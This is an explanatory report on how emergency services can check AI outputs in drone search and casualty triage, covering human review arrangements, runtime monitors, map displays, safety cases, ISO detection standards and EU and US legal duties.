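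The log should also include outputs that staff withheld and images that the software failed to process. At Dekle Beach, the researchers discovered how much the labels had changed only because they later obtained the full-resolution image. If an agency counts only the maps it sends out, a system that often fails before producing a usable map will seem more reliable than it is.

Agencies need to keep the images for years because a missing person may not be found for a long time. Ivaldo lay on Monviso for most of a year. If searchers ever learn where Wu-Murad was, they could check the drone images to see whether she was in any of them. They could also run newer software on the same images, which would test it on a real missing person instead of a volunteer in a bright jacket.

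Damage maps can be checked more quickly because inspectors can still visit the buildings afterwards. An agency could randomly choose 59 buildings that the software labelled undamaged and have each one inspected. If all 59 were undamaged, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of the "undamaged" labels on that map were wrong. The inspectors should not see the software's labels beforehand, and they need to look inside the buildings for flood damage.

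## Checking a single output during an incident

A commander looking at a casualty map has only minutes to decide whether to believe it. In that time, a person can look at the images, software can compare findings or check its own inputs, and a drone can sometimes fly back for a better view.

The obvious way to check an output is to look at the images, but it is also the slowest. Murphy and Manzini say in *The African Mirror* that a person needs one to three minutes to scan one high-resolution drone image. A single 20-minute flight can produce over 800 images. Gotovac, Zelenika and colleagues (2020) report in *Visual-Based Person Detection for Search-and-Rescue with UAS* that Croatian mountain rescuers need 5 to 45 seconds per image, depending on how cluttered it is.

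| Time per image | All 1,000 images | 50 images flagged by software |
|---|---|---|
| 5–45 seconds | 1.4–12.5 hours | 4–38 minutes |
| 1–3 minutes | 17–50 hours | 50–150 minutes |

Software makes the job manageable, but the reviewer doesn't see the other 950 images. If the missing person appears in only one of them, a random sample of 50 has about a 5% chance of including it. A reviewer with spare time would do better to look at unflagged images of the sectors where the person is most likely to be. Murphy and Manzini also want software to rank the images by how strong the signs of a person are, so a reviewer can work down the list until time runs out.

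### Serial and parallel checks

Suppose the software and the reviewer each independently miss 20% of people. If the reviewer sees only the images the software flags, the pair finds someone only when both succeed, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. The pair misses the other 36%, more than either would miss alone. If both search every image and either can raise the alarm, the pair misses someone only when both fail, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time.

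In what engineers call a serial arrangement, an image counts as marked only if both the software and the reviewer mark it. In a parallel arrangement, a mark from either is enough. The serial arrangement produces fewer false alarms. If the software and the reviewer each independently mark 5% of empty images by mistake, it leaves two or three false alarms per 1,000 empty images, compared with about 98 for the parallel arrangement.

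All these figures assume that the two make their errors independently, and they often don't, because the same people are hard for both to see. Suppose 80% of casualties lie in the open, where each checker misses 5%, and 20% lie under cover, where each misses 80%. Each still misses 20% overall, but the results for the pair change:

| Arrangement | Missed if errors are independent | Missed if both struggle with people under cover |
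|---|---|---|
| Serial: reviewer sees only flagged images | 36% | 27% |
| Parallel: both search everything | 4% | 13% |

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives the general formula. Its example is software that marks possible cancers on breast X-rays.

P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the detector and the reviewer tend to fail on the same cases. Here it is 0.09, which raises the chance that both fail from 4% to 13%. It can also be negative, if each does well on the cases the other tends to miss. A detector with mediocre overall recall could therefore complement reviewers better than a more accurate one, if it finds the people in dull clothing whom reviewers overlook.

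The reviewer also has to judge whether what she or the AI has noticed is a real person. If she wrongly dismisses 10% of the real people either of them notices, the share missed rises from 4% to 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.10, or 13.6%, even if their errors are independent.

A check can be parallel on paper and serial in practice. Users of the cancer software had firm instructions not to ignore unmarked areas, but Strigini and colleagues doubted that instructions alone would keep a reader's search separate from the marks. They therefore proposed a second formula, which makes no such assumption:

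P(miss) = P(miss | marked) × P(marked) + P(miss | unmarked) × P(unmarked)

Suppose a reviewer finds everyone the software marks but, because she relies on the marks, misses half of the people it leaves unmarked. Together, they miss 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of people instead of 4%.

A service can protect the reviewer's independence by hiding the markers until she has searched the image, as in Kunar's mammogram experiment. If the service has two reviewers, one can check the flagged images while the other starts on the unflagged ones.

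Gotovac and colleagues tested rescue experts on images from staged searches, with and without the software's marks. The software had higher recall than the experts, and the experts were more accurate on marked images than on raw ones. This supports showing people the marks, but not hiding the unmarked images.

Some designs require more people to confirm a detection. In a river rescue described in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (2020), a drone that detects a victim raises an alert and keeps tracking. The drone commander checks the images and confirms the find, then the incident commander confirms it again before sending a boat. If the drone and the two commanders each independently rejected 10% of the real victims they assessed, about 27% of victims would be missed. The commanders would probably do better with live video of someone in the water, but a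 second confirmation can only reduce the number of finds.

### Filling gaps with a Bayesian network

Software can also check a reading against other findings about the same casualty, as the Bayesian network that filled in missing entries for a triage robot does. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2025) and the 2026 paper on the same robot both describe this network. Both papers report the same two DARPA runs, so they count as one experiment.

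The network has a node for each finding, such as severe bleeding, a head injury or closed eyes. Arrows run from causes to effects, for example from an amputated leg to severe bleeding. Each node has a table giving the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents, the nodes with arrows pointing to it. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete description of the casualty:

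P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

The team had no data from real disasters to fill the tables, so it turned the three experts' statements into numbers. "Almost always causes" became a probability of 0.8 to 0.95, and a moderate association became 0.4 to 0.6. The experts then reviewed the draft and challenged its assumptions.

The network can also infer against the direction of its arrows, such as from closed eyes to a head wound. It gives a 0.7 probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes. Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of casualties have head wounds and that 20% of the others have closed eyes. If a camera detects closed eyes but can't detect whether there is a head wound, the probability of one rises from 0.30 to 0.21 / (0.21 + 0.14) = 0.60. When a sensor fails, the network estimates the missing value from the other sensors' readings.

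The comparison covered 11 casualties on a staged battlefield and nine in a convoy ambush. A hardware failure ruled out a third run. With the network, the robot's score rose from 25 to 61 out of 132 points in the first scenario and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in the second. The share of attempted entries that were right rose only from 46% to 56%, so most of the gain came from attempting more. The results varied a lot by finding:

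| Finding | Vision models alone (right / attempted) | With the network (right / attempted) |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 6 / 12 | 12 / 19 |
| Breathing difficulty | 5 / 6 | 16 / 19 |
| Head injury | 0 / 0 | 15 / 19 |
| Arm injury | 3 / 14 | 8 / 19 |
| Speech | 3 / 8 | 7 / 19 |
| Movement | 0 / 0 | 8 / 19 |

If 15 of the 19 casualties had no head injury, a program that always answered "normal" would have matched the network's head-injury result. The result would then be less impressive than it looks, even though the vision models had supplied no entries at all. Rusiecki and colleagues compare the network with a program that picks among the possible answers at random, which is easier to beat. A program that always gives the most common answer would be a fairer baseline.

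The results also don't show that the network can resolve disagreements between sensors. For every finding, the network filled at least as many blanks as it gained right answers, so it may never have corrected a wrong entry. The design makes corrections unlikely because the network treats each label from a vision model as fact, and the vision models supplied no confidence figures it could have used to discount a label.

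Treating labels as facts can make the network overconfident. Suppose a model reports an amputation, and the table gives a 0.9 probability of severe bleeding after an amputation. If such reports are right only half the time, and 20% of people without an amputation bleed severely, the true probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. On arm injuries, the vision models were right in 3 of 14 attempts. Rusiecki and colleagues plan to add confidence figures so that the network can give less weight to unreliable sources, such as a colour camera in smoke.

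### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks outputs while the system is in use and warns when one should not be trusted. It is meant to identify the particular images on which the detector has failed, whereas a conformal threshold limits the average miss rate.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, sort monitors into three types:

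- Operating-condition monitors apply fixed rules, for example that the aircraft must be within a certain range of heights and angles.
- Unfamiliar-input monitors compare an image with the training images, using properties such as brightness and the amount of edge detail.
- Model-behaviour monitors look for unusual patterns inside the detector as it processes the image.

A rule about operating conditions may be the most worthwhile check for search drones. Software can calculate how much ground each pixel covers from the drone's height, camera and viewing angle. At Dekle Beach, where the damage model received an image with 25 cm pixels, a limit on pixel size could have stopped the software from labelling any buildings. If the height or camera angle is unknown, as it often is, the rule should treat the image as unassessed.

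SafeML, which researchers have put on search drones, monitors for unfamiliar inputs. It compares a sliding window of recent images with a reference set drawn from the training data of the drone's person detector, and reports lower confidence in the detector as the two sets diverge. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-drone system that combines SafeML with two other tools. One examines activity inside the detector, and the other estimates how serious it would be to miss a person and can make the drone scan an area again.

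Nikolaou and colleagues report that the system instructed the drone to descend when the combined uncertainty passed 90% at high altitude. Uncertainty then fell to about 75%, with a reported accuracy of 99.8%. An uncertainty of 75% alongside near-perfect accuracy can't be the probability of an error, so an operator would not know how to interpret it. They also don't report how many people were missed before or after the descent, or how many errors the monitor caught. Descending may not always help, since the detector that Venkat and Anjali trained on images taken from high altitude did far worse at 9 metres than at 117 metres.

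A sliding window suits gradual changes, such as fog moving in. It is less likely to react to one man under a blanket in otherwise ordinary footage.

Newer studies do count errors, although they use road scenes, runways and everyday photographs instead of drone searches. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor for a car's laser scanner that looks for signs of missed objects in the detector's internal activity over several frames. Dario and colleagues ran all three types of monitor together on 2,212 synthetic images of runways. The last two columns of the table follow from their published rates:

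| Monitor and setting | Faulty images caught | Good images rejected | Rejected per 1,000 images | Faulty share of accepted images (before monitoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yatbaz and colleagues, strict | 95% | 76% | 788 | 3.6% (15.3%) |
| Yatbaz and colleagues, lenient | 50% | 24% | 279 | 10.6% (15.3%) |
| Dario and colleagues, all three types | 48% | 39% | 408 | 17.7% (20.2%) |

The runway monitors caught about half of the faulty images but rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the faulty ones, so the images that passed were only slightly more reliable than the full set. Yatbaz and colleagues' strict setting passes only about a fifth of images, but those are much more reliable.

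The detector's confidence is a poor indicator of whether it has missed something. When Yatbaz and colleagues used low confidence to flag frames with missed objects, the method did worse than chance, probably because those frames tend to contain more objects overall, and the detector assigns high confidence to some of them. At a crash with ten passengers, the detector could report six with high confidence and miss the other four.

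Image-quality checks work well against some faults and badly against others. The unfamiliar-input monitor in the runway study rejected nearly every image with added noise, including those the detector had handled correctly. With a moderate amount of "frosted" blur, it caught 16% of the faulty images, fewer than random rejection at the same rate would have caught. Detectors can also succeed on unusual images and fail on ordinary ones, so detecting unfamiliar images is not the same as detecting errors.

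Training a monitor on the detector's actual misses seems to work better than testing for unfamiliar input. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) trained one to compare a person detector's internal features with those of a general-purpose image model. On everyday photographs, the detector found 64.3% of people overall and 84.5% of those in images that the monitor accepted. With three standard tests for unfamiliar input, the second figure was only 65.1 to 65.5%. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people found only from 66.1% to 71.4%, so it helped much less in conditions where rescuers would particularly want a warning.

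A monitor's performance also depends on the detector and the place. In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) tested one monitoring method with two detectors on two sets of driving images. The method failed to flag between 3% and 21% of the images in which the detector had missed objects. A rescue service would have to test a monitor with its own detector and footage before relying on it.

Another check is to compare sensors. Colour cameras work poorly in the dark, and Gotovac and colleagues consider thermal cameras unsuitable for hot Mediterranean summers, so the two may fail at different times. Radar can detect the chest movement of someone breathing. If the colour camera shows a person and the thermal camera doesn't, the shape could be a rock, someone in a sleeping bag or a body that has cooled. The disagreement is a reason to look again, not to delete the marker. If neither camera shows a person,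 that is only weak evidence that nobody is there when dense branches block both views.

A drone can sometimes check an uncertain detection itself. *Reducing Object Detection Uncertainty from RGB and Thermal Data* (2023) describes one with colour and thermal cameras that plans its own movements to get a better view. This can resolve doubtful detections, but it doesn't help find a person the detector missed, because the drone has no detection to investigate.

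Abstention, where the software declines to give an answer, is harder to use in a search than in a vehicle. A car can slow down and an aircraft can abandon a landing, but an image that the monitor rejects leaves ground unsearched. If a monitor rejected 408 of 1,000 drone images, a person spending one to three minutes on each would need 7 to 20 hours to review them, which would use up much of the time the detector had saved. For now, a search team may get more from a few rules with an obvious remedy, such as wiping the lens or flying lower, than from a general warning that something may be wrong.

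### What the map should show

Whatever checks a service can afford, some outputs will remain unchecked, and the display should make clear which ones. The table shows how this might look at the coach crash:

| Item | Display that hides the gap | Display that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Pulse | 75 | Not measured: no radar result |
| Severe bleeding | No | No blood seen, left side hidden; photo taken 9 minutes ago |
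| Head injury | None | Inferred from other findings, head not seen |
| Wood below the road | Blank | Searched once, about a 40% chance of finding a person there |
| Quarry | Blank | Not searched |

A map should mark the ground that no camera saw, along with any images that the software failed to process or a monitor rejected. Otherwise an unsearched area looks the same as one that was searched and found empty. For searched ground, the map should show the probability of detection, so that planners don't treat an empty result as proof that nothing is there.

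Injuries also need separate symbols for "nothing found" and "not assessed". DARPA's scoring sheet already has a code for when a robot could not test alertness, distinct from "normal" and "absent". Values inferred by a Bayesian network need another label, because the network can fill in almost every blank and make a casualty the robot barely saw look fully examined.

The source image lets a medic catch some errors at a glance, such as a casualty marker placed on a hot engine part. It should show enough of the surroundings for her to notice a second person beside the first. If an entry has no source image, she can tell that nobody has seen the injury.

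The display should also show how old each reading is, because a patient whose reading was reassuring nine minutes ago may have collapsed since. The triage robot's models already attach a time to every prediction, so showing it should be easy.

Software should never lower a casualty's priority based only on a negative result from an automated detector. Suppose 30% of casualties are bleeding severely, and a detector catches 60% of them while raising a false alarm on 20% of the others. After a negative result, the probability of severe bleeding is still 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 18%. Moving such a casualty down the list would be reckless when a medic could look for the bleeding directly.

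If a positive reading can raise a patient's priority but a negative one can't lower it, false alarms accumulate. With five independent readings at a 20% false alarm rate, 67% of the people who are not bleeding would get at least one false positive. The software should therefore combine repeated readings before it raises anyone's priority, and medics must be able to lower a priority after seeing the patient.

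Medics may not notice these labels. Swedish dispatchers followed high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations almost equally often, even though the recommendations were colour-coded by confidence. A service should run an exercise to test whether its crews treat "not assessed" differently from "none".

### The time that checks take

The main objection to these checks is that patients can die while responders make them. If a commander spends 15 seconds on the photograph of each of 20 casualties, the last casualty waits five minutes, which is DARPA's limit for treating life-threatening bleeding.

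Computing time is rarely a problem. The Bayesian network takes less than a millisecond per update, and the cross-frame part of Yatbaz and colleagues' monitor takes about 0.16 milliseconds. Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor is slower because it runs a second large image model, but they suggest running it only every few frames. Checks that need people or flying time are more demanding.

Checking a marker's photograph before sending a crew can do more harm than good, because the reviewer may dismiss a real casualty. If the check takes 20 seconds and can save a ten-minute walk, it saves time overall when more than one marker in 30 is false. But suppose 90% of markers are real, the reviewer wrongly dismisses 5% of those, and the service considers a missed casualty as bad as 49 wasted walks. For each marker, the check then saves at most 0.1 walks and does expected harm equal to 0.9 × 0.05 × 49,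 or about 2.2 walks, so the service would do better to send crews to every marker.

The reviewer can still help without delaying anyone by looking at the photographs while the crews are on their way. She can change the order of visits if one casualty looks worse than its icon indicates, and call a crew back only when she is almost certain that the marker is false.

Waiting for a check makes more sense before a decision that is hard to reverse, such as recording someone as dead or moving searchers out of a wood. A second look at the images of the wood may take half an hour, but if the team leaves too early, anyone still lying there may have to wait until morning.

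## Safety cases, test standards and legal duties

Once a service has test results, someone has to decide whether they are good enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A test standard sets the test and the pass mark in advance. The law can require either kind of evidence and specify who must produce it.

### A safety case for finding wildfires from space

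The University of York and Craft Prospect, a Glasgow company, have published what they believe is the first fully developed safety case for a machine-learning component. *Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) describes eight small satellites that would photograph Oregon. A neural network on board each satellite would mark the burning pixels, and the satellite would send down a short text alert with the fire's position.

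The team used AMLAS, a University of York method with six stages: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. The method starts with the system's hazards, which would be the same without machine learning. The two hazards here are that the fire service misses a fire or goes to one that doesn't exist. The team turned each hazard into requirements for the whole system, and then into requirements for the model.

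| Hazard | Whole system | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Missed fire | Find 95% of active fires the satellite photographs | Find 95% of real fires above a set intensity |
| Missed fire | Place the fire within 200 m | Mark nothing 6 or more pixels (180 m) outside the real fire |
| Missed fire | Alert services within 3 hours of the fire starting | None, because this depends on how often satellites pass |
| False fire | At most 52 false alarms a month | At most 52 false alarms a month |

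The tolerated miss rate of 5% matches that of FIRMS, NASA's existing satellite fire service. Matching the existing service is a reasonable starting point, and easier to agree on than how bad a missed fire is. But the model requirements leave out fires under 30 metres across, low-intensity fires and fires at night. Suppose 40 of 100 new fires fall into those groups. A model that finds 57 of the other 60 meets the 95% requirement even if it reports none of the 40, and so misses 43 fires in total. A supplier who promises to find "95% of visible casualties" could similarly leave out casualties who are hard to see.

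The team trained the model on 2018 satellite images of South America. A set of rules had labelled the fires automatically, and nobody had corrected the labels by hand. On 1,000 test tiles from the same source, the model had eight misses and no false alarms. However, the scoring was lenient. A false alarm counted only if the overlap score for the non-burning area fell below 0.99. In a tile of 48 by 48 pixels with no fire, the model could therefore mark 23 pixels (about two hectares) as burning without this counting as a false alarm.

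A separate team then chose verification images from new places, including New Zealand forest, North Dakota farmland and Tokyo, without telling the developers which images contained fires. This was the best part of the evidence, and it showed a serious fault. The model failed on every urban image, with many false detections. It also failed on one other image because it put the fire in the wrong place, and the reason remains unclear.

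Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the safety case should list urban areas as a limitation of use. Disclosing this is honest, but their requirements had included urban land, and fires near towns threaten the most people. The verification team also tested no fires between 30 and 100 metres across, although the requirements covered those sizes. It chose only fires over 100 metres and fires under 30 metres, and the smaller ones were outside the requirements.

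The satellites have not flown with the model, so the deployment evidence comes from a simulation using real images of Oregon. The team had planned to check the results against FIRMS, but the two sets of images came from different times. People judged the detections by eye instead, using three rules for doubtful cases:

| Rule | Missed fires | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 |
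| Critical | 7 | 96 |

The model made 921 detections, so even the critical rule gives a miss rate below 1%. The true rate may be higher, because the people looking for missed fires could see which areas the model had marked.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker still. Hawkins and colleagues say the critical result "marginally missed" the limit of 52, but 96 is nearly double that. The limit is monthly, whereas the counts appear to come from a single satellite pass. Under the moderate rule, two such passes would exceed it. The limit is also the number of false alarms that FIRMS produces in a month across the United States. Oregon covers less than 3% of the country, so its share by area would be one or two.

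### Arguments written to persuade

The British military definition that Hawkins and colleagues use calls for a "compelling" case, and the main criticism of safety cases stems from that requirement. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people asked to show a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its safety case had missed the dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe.

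Defenders reply that an explicit argument is easier to criticise. The wildfire case supports them. Readers can find the problem with the 52 false alarms only because Hawkins and colleagues explain where the number came from. They could not have found it from a brochure that gave only the claim "over 99% of fires detected".

This reply works only if someone outside the project reads the safety case and has the power to reject it. A small mountain rescue team is unlikely to have an engineer free for a week, so it would make sense for a national body to review each product once and publish its objections. The reviewer should also insist that developers set the scoring rules before seeing any results, because if they choose among three rules afterwards, they can too easily pick the one that their product passes.

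A safety case for casualty detection would also need a wider scope than the York case, which covers only the model and leaves the satellite, the radio links and the fire service's response to a separate case. Much of the danger with a casualty map lies outside the model, such as when markers merge, radio messages get lost or a medic doesn't look where there is no marker.

### Standards for pools and ships

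Two international standards cover cameras and sensors that detect people in mortal danger, but no equivalent exists for drones used to find casualties. ISO 20380 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2017) sets requirements for software that detects drowning in public pools, and ISO 21195 (ISO, 2020) sets them for systems that detect people falling from ships.

| | ISO 20380 (pools) | ISO 21195 (ships) |
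|---|---|---|
| What the system must detect | A body lying still on the bottom | A person going over the side |
| Test target | A dummy | A manikin of a set size |
| Trials | Spread across the pool | Controlled tests, then tests on a ship |
| Required detection rate | At least 80% | A minimum below 97% |
| Time | Alarm within 15 seconds of the body lying still | Pictures to the operator within 5 seconds of the alert |
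| False alarms | At most five a day per pool, on average | Fewer than one a day |
| Conditions | Agreed minimum lighting | Waves up to 2.5 m, no rain or snow, speed up to 25 knots |
| Who tests | The supplier, in the pool itself | An accredited laboratory, or the maker with outside approval |

Missing one body in five is tolerable only because a lifeguard is also watching, and ISO states that the systems are not designed to reduce lifeguard numbers. At a crash at night, there may be nobody else watching the field, so a casualty detector would need a higher pass mark or a crew that searches the ground anyway.

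The false alarm limit for pools is generous too. It allows five a day, or about 1,800 a year, while a pool may go for years without a drowning. Lifeguards told researchers that false alarms distracted them and left them with little trust in the system.

Those researchers worked for ukactive, a British trade body for the fitness industry, whose *Drowning Detection System Research Project* (2021) describes tests of four installed systems, each in a different pool. The test requires detections to come within two seconds of the set alarm time, and 46% did, well short of 80%. But 84% came within 30 seconds. Most of the difference arose because systems raised the alarm too early, which counts as a failure in the test even though it would benefit a swimmer. The testers also had to judge by eye when the dummy had stopped moving, and a two-second margin leaves little room for error.

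The results were more worrying in conditions that the standard leaves out. Performance fell when at least ten people were swimming, especially with a smaller and more lifelike dummy, and it was worse in the corners than in the rest of the pool. The team also found that pool operators had little awareness of the tests they were supposed to carry out.

ISO 20380 also covers only motionless bodies on the pool bottom, because that is what the software of the time could recognise. ISO acknowledges that such systems can miss people floating at or just below the surface. According to ISO, a draft standard, ISO 20288, would test for involuntary submersion from the beginning, before the person lies still.

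The ship standard is stricter about false alarms, and two makers report good results against it. In COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system*, the maker reports 0.45 false alarms a day and no misses in more than 100 test launches, by day and night. For 100 launches, the zero-miss formula gives an upper bound of about 3% on the miss rate, but only for one ship and one size of manikin.

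A rival, Zelim, reports that its system had a 97% detection rate over 90 days on a cruise ship, above the required minimum (*Zelim's ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System*, press release in The Maritime Executive, 2026). Lloyd's Register, which independently certifies ships and their equipment, certified the system. The release doesn't give the number of test falls. If there were 100, the true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 99%.

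Neither figure is much evidence of how well systems detect children. ISO 21195 requires systems to detect people taller than 1.466 metres, which leaves out most primary school pupils. Zelim says its system also detects these children. ISO admits that nobody can currently quantify how much worse a system performs with smaller people or in weather outside the stated limits.

### What a casualty-detection test would contain

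The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has laid some of the groundwork by developing test methods for response robots, many of which the standards organisation ASTM International has published. In these tests, robots climb stairs and cross rough ground, and operators read eye charts through the robots' cameras. In the drone versions, pilots line up the camera with targets at the bottom of buckets and report what they can see. Operators repeat each task many times, so a buyer can compare machines on the same course.

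These tests would be a sensible first stage, although they measure the machine and its operator rather than whether software recognises a person. If a pilot cannot read a chart from search height, the picture is probably too poor for a detector, and there is little point in testing the software until someone has fixed the camera or lowered the drone.

In the second stage, the drone would search for heated manikins and volunteers in dull clothes. They should lie in the open, under branches and partly covered by blankets, and some should be the size of children. The buyer should choose a site that the supplier has never seen. Other people should be walking about, since results in the pool tests got worse with swimmers in the water. The organisers would count misses among everyone they had placed, including those the drone never photographed, and would report each group separately.

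Supporting a 5% miss rate takes 59 trials without a miss in each condition, or 236 trials for four conditions. With ten people on the ground per flight, this requires at least 24 flights, and more if people at the same site don't count as independent trials. That is expensive for one fire service, but a national test centre could afford it and publish the results for everyone.

The test should also include flights over empty ground, because real searches mostly cover empty ground. A commander could use the number of false alarms per square kilometre, or per hour of flying, to estimate how many crews the markers will occupy. The test should measure speed as the time from take-off until the marker reaches the medic's phone, and should never penalise the system for an early detection.

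After that, the service would have to keep testing. ISO 20380 provides for daily and half-yearly tests, and a rescue team could hide manikins during its ordinary training. The team should repeat a larger set of trials after each software update. These tests would not show how crews use the map, so the final stage would be an exercise with planted misses, based on the experiments on operators.

### The European Union's AI Act

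The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Point 5(d) of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, covers AI that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, dispatches first responders or prioritises their dispatch. It also mentions "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". Organisations that provide search and rescue may count as first responders, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026).

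The Commission gives examples of where it would draw the line:

| System | Proposed status |
|---|---|
| Assistant that listens to emergency calls for signs of a threat to life | High-risk |
| Software that transcribes calls and picks out keywords | Outside point 5(d) |
| Wildfire software that recommends where to send staff | High-risk |
| Model of how a wildfire might spread, with no link to dispatch | Outside point 5(d) |
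| Display of where casualties are and their temperatures, using drones and robots | Inside point 5(d), but exempt |

The first example closely matches the cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen, and the last is close to the casualty maps that drone teams are building. The Commission would exempt such a display because it "merely provides existing and factual information" and does not evaluate that information for triage. A map that colours casualties red or yellow would not be exempt, because the colours are triage categories. So the Pennsylvania system would probably be high-risk, while a drone that only marks people's positions might not be.

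This distinction is hard to defend. A temperature reading may be a fact, but the map's markers and blank areas are a detector's predictions of where there are people and where there are none. At the coach crash, the four passengers without markers could wait longer for help than the man whose marker was the wrong colour. The Act also allows an exemption only where the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or rights, including by not materially influencing decisions, and a casualty map is meant to influence where crews go.

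The Commission could still change the draft guidelines. It presented them on 19 May 2026 and invited comments until 23 June, but there is no formal timetable for adoption, according to *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Software that measures a pulse or judges an injury may also be a medical device. If it is one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it, it is high-risk on that basis, regardless of the exemption in point 5(d).

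For high-risk systems, Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the maker must state in the instructions what the accuracy is and how it was measured. The Act sets no maximum miss rate. A maker could report an average precision of 0.80 on wilderness photographs without reporting how often the system misses a person in a brown jacket.

Article 14 requires makers to design systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The robot experiment in the smoke-filled hallway suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. A maker who wants to show that oversight works should measure how often crews find the people the software missed.

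None of these duties applies yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the start date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

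Systems on the market before those dates are largely exempt until their design changes significantly. Under the original Act, however, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Most fire and ambulance services are public authorities, so an older system could remain in use for more than three years without meeting the new requirements.

### The United States

Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. The exemption does not cover software that analyses a medical image or signal, and it applies only if the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice.

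In 2022 guidance, the FDA reasoned that a clinician facing a time-critical decision may have no time for such a review, so software for those decisions remains a device. It also counted ordinary pictures as medical images if software analyses them for a medical purpose. On that reading, a program that judges bleeding from drone video is a device, while one that only finds people probably isn't. The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026, but the limit on image analysis is in the statute, so guidance cannot remove it.

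The federal rules on "high-impact" AI come from a memorandum that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI counts as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as health and safety. A casualty map that a federal disaster team relied on would seem to qualify. Federal agencies must test high-impact AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it and train the people who operate it. The memorandum does not bind cities or counties, which run most of the police and fire departments that fly drones to emergencies.

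### Who has to do the checking

These rules place most of the responsibility on the maker. In the EU, makers of systems under point 5(d) assess their own compliance without an outside body, unless the product also falls under other safety law. The FDA also holds the maker responsible. ISO 21195 is stricter because it requires a laboratory or classification society to at least approve the maker's tests.

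Buyers have lighter duties than makers. Under the AI Act, a service that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its logs. The service does not have to repeat the maker's accuracy tests under local conditions. The American memorandum requires the agency using the system to test it, but applies only within the federal government.

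The maker cannot know the local woods, weather and radio coverage, and the medic at the scene has no time to test anything. Only the buyer can check that the system works under local conditions, and the best time to do so is before paying. ISO 20380, which covers drowning detection systems in public swimming pools, requires the supplier to study the pool, map the areas the system cannot cover, and include the study and map in the contract. A rescue service could ask for the same, together with a trial on its own ground and the right to refuse the system if it misses too many people.
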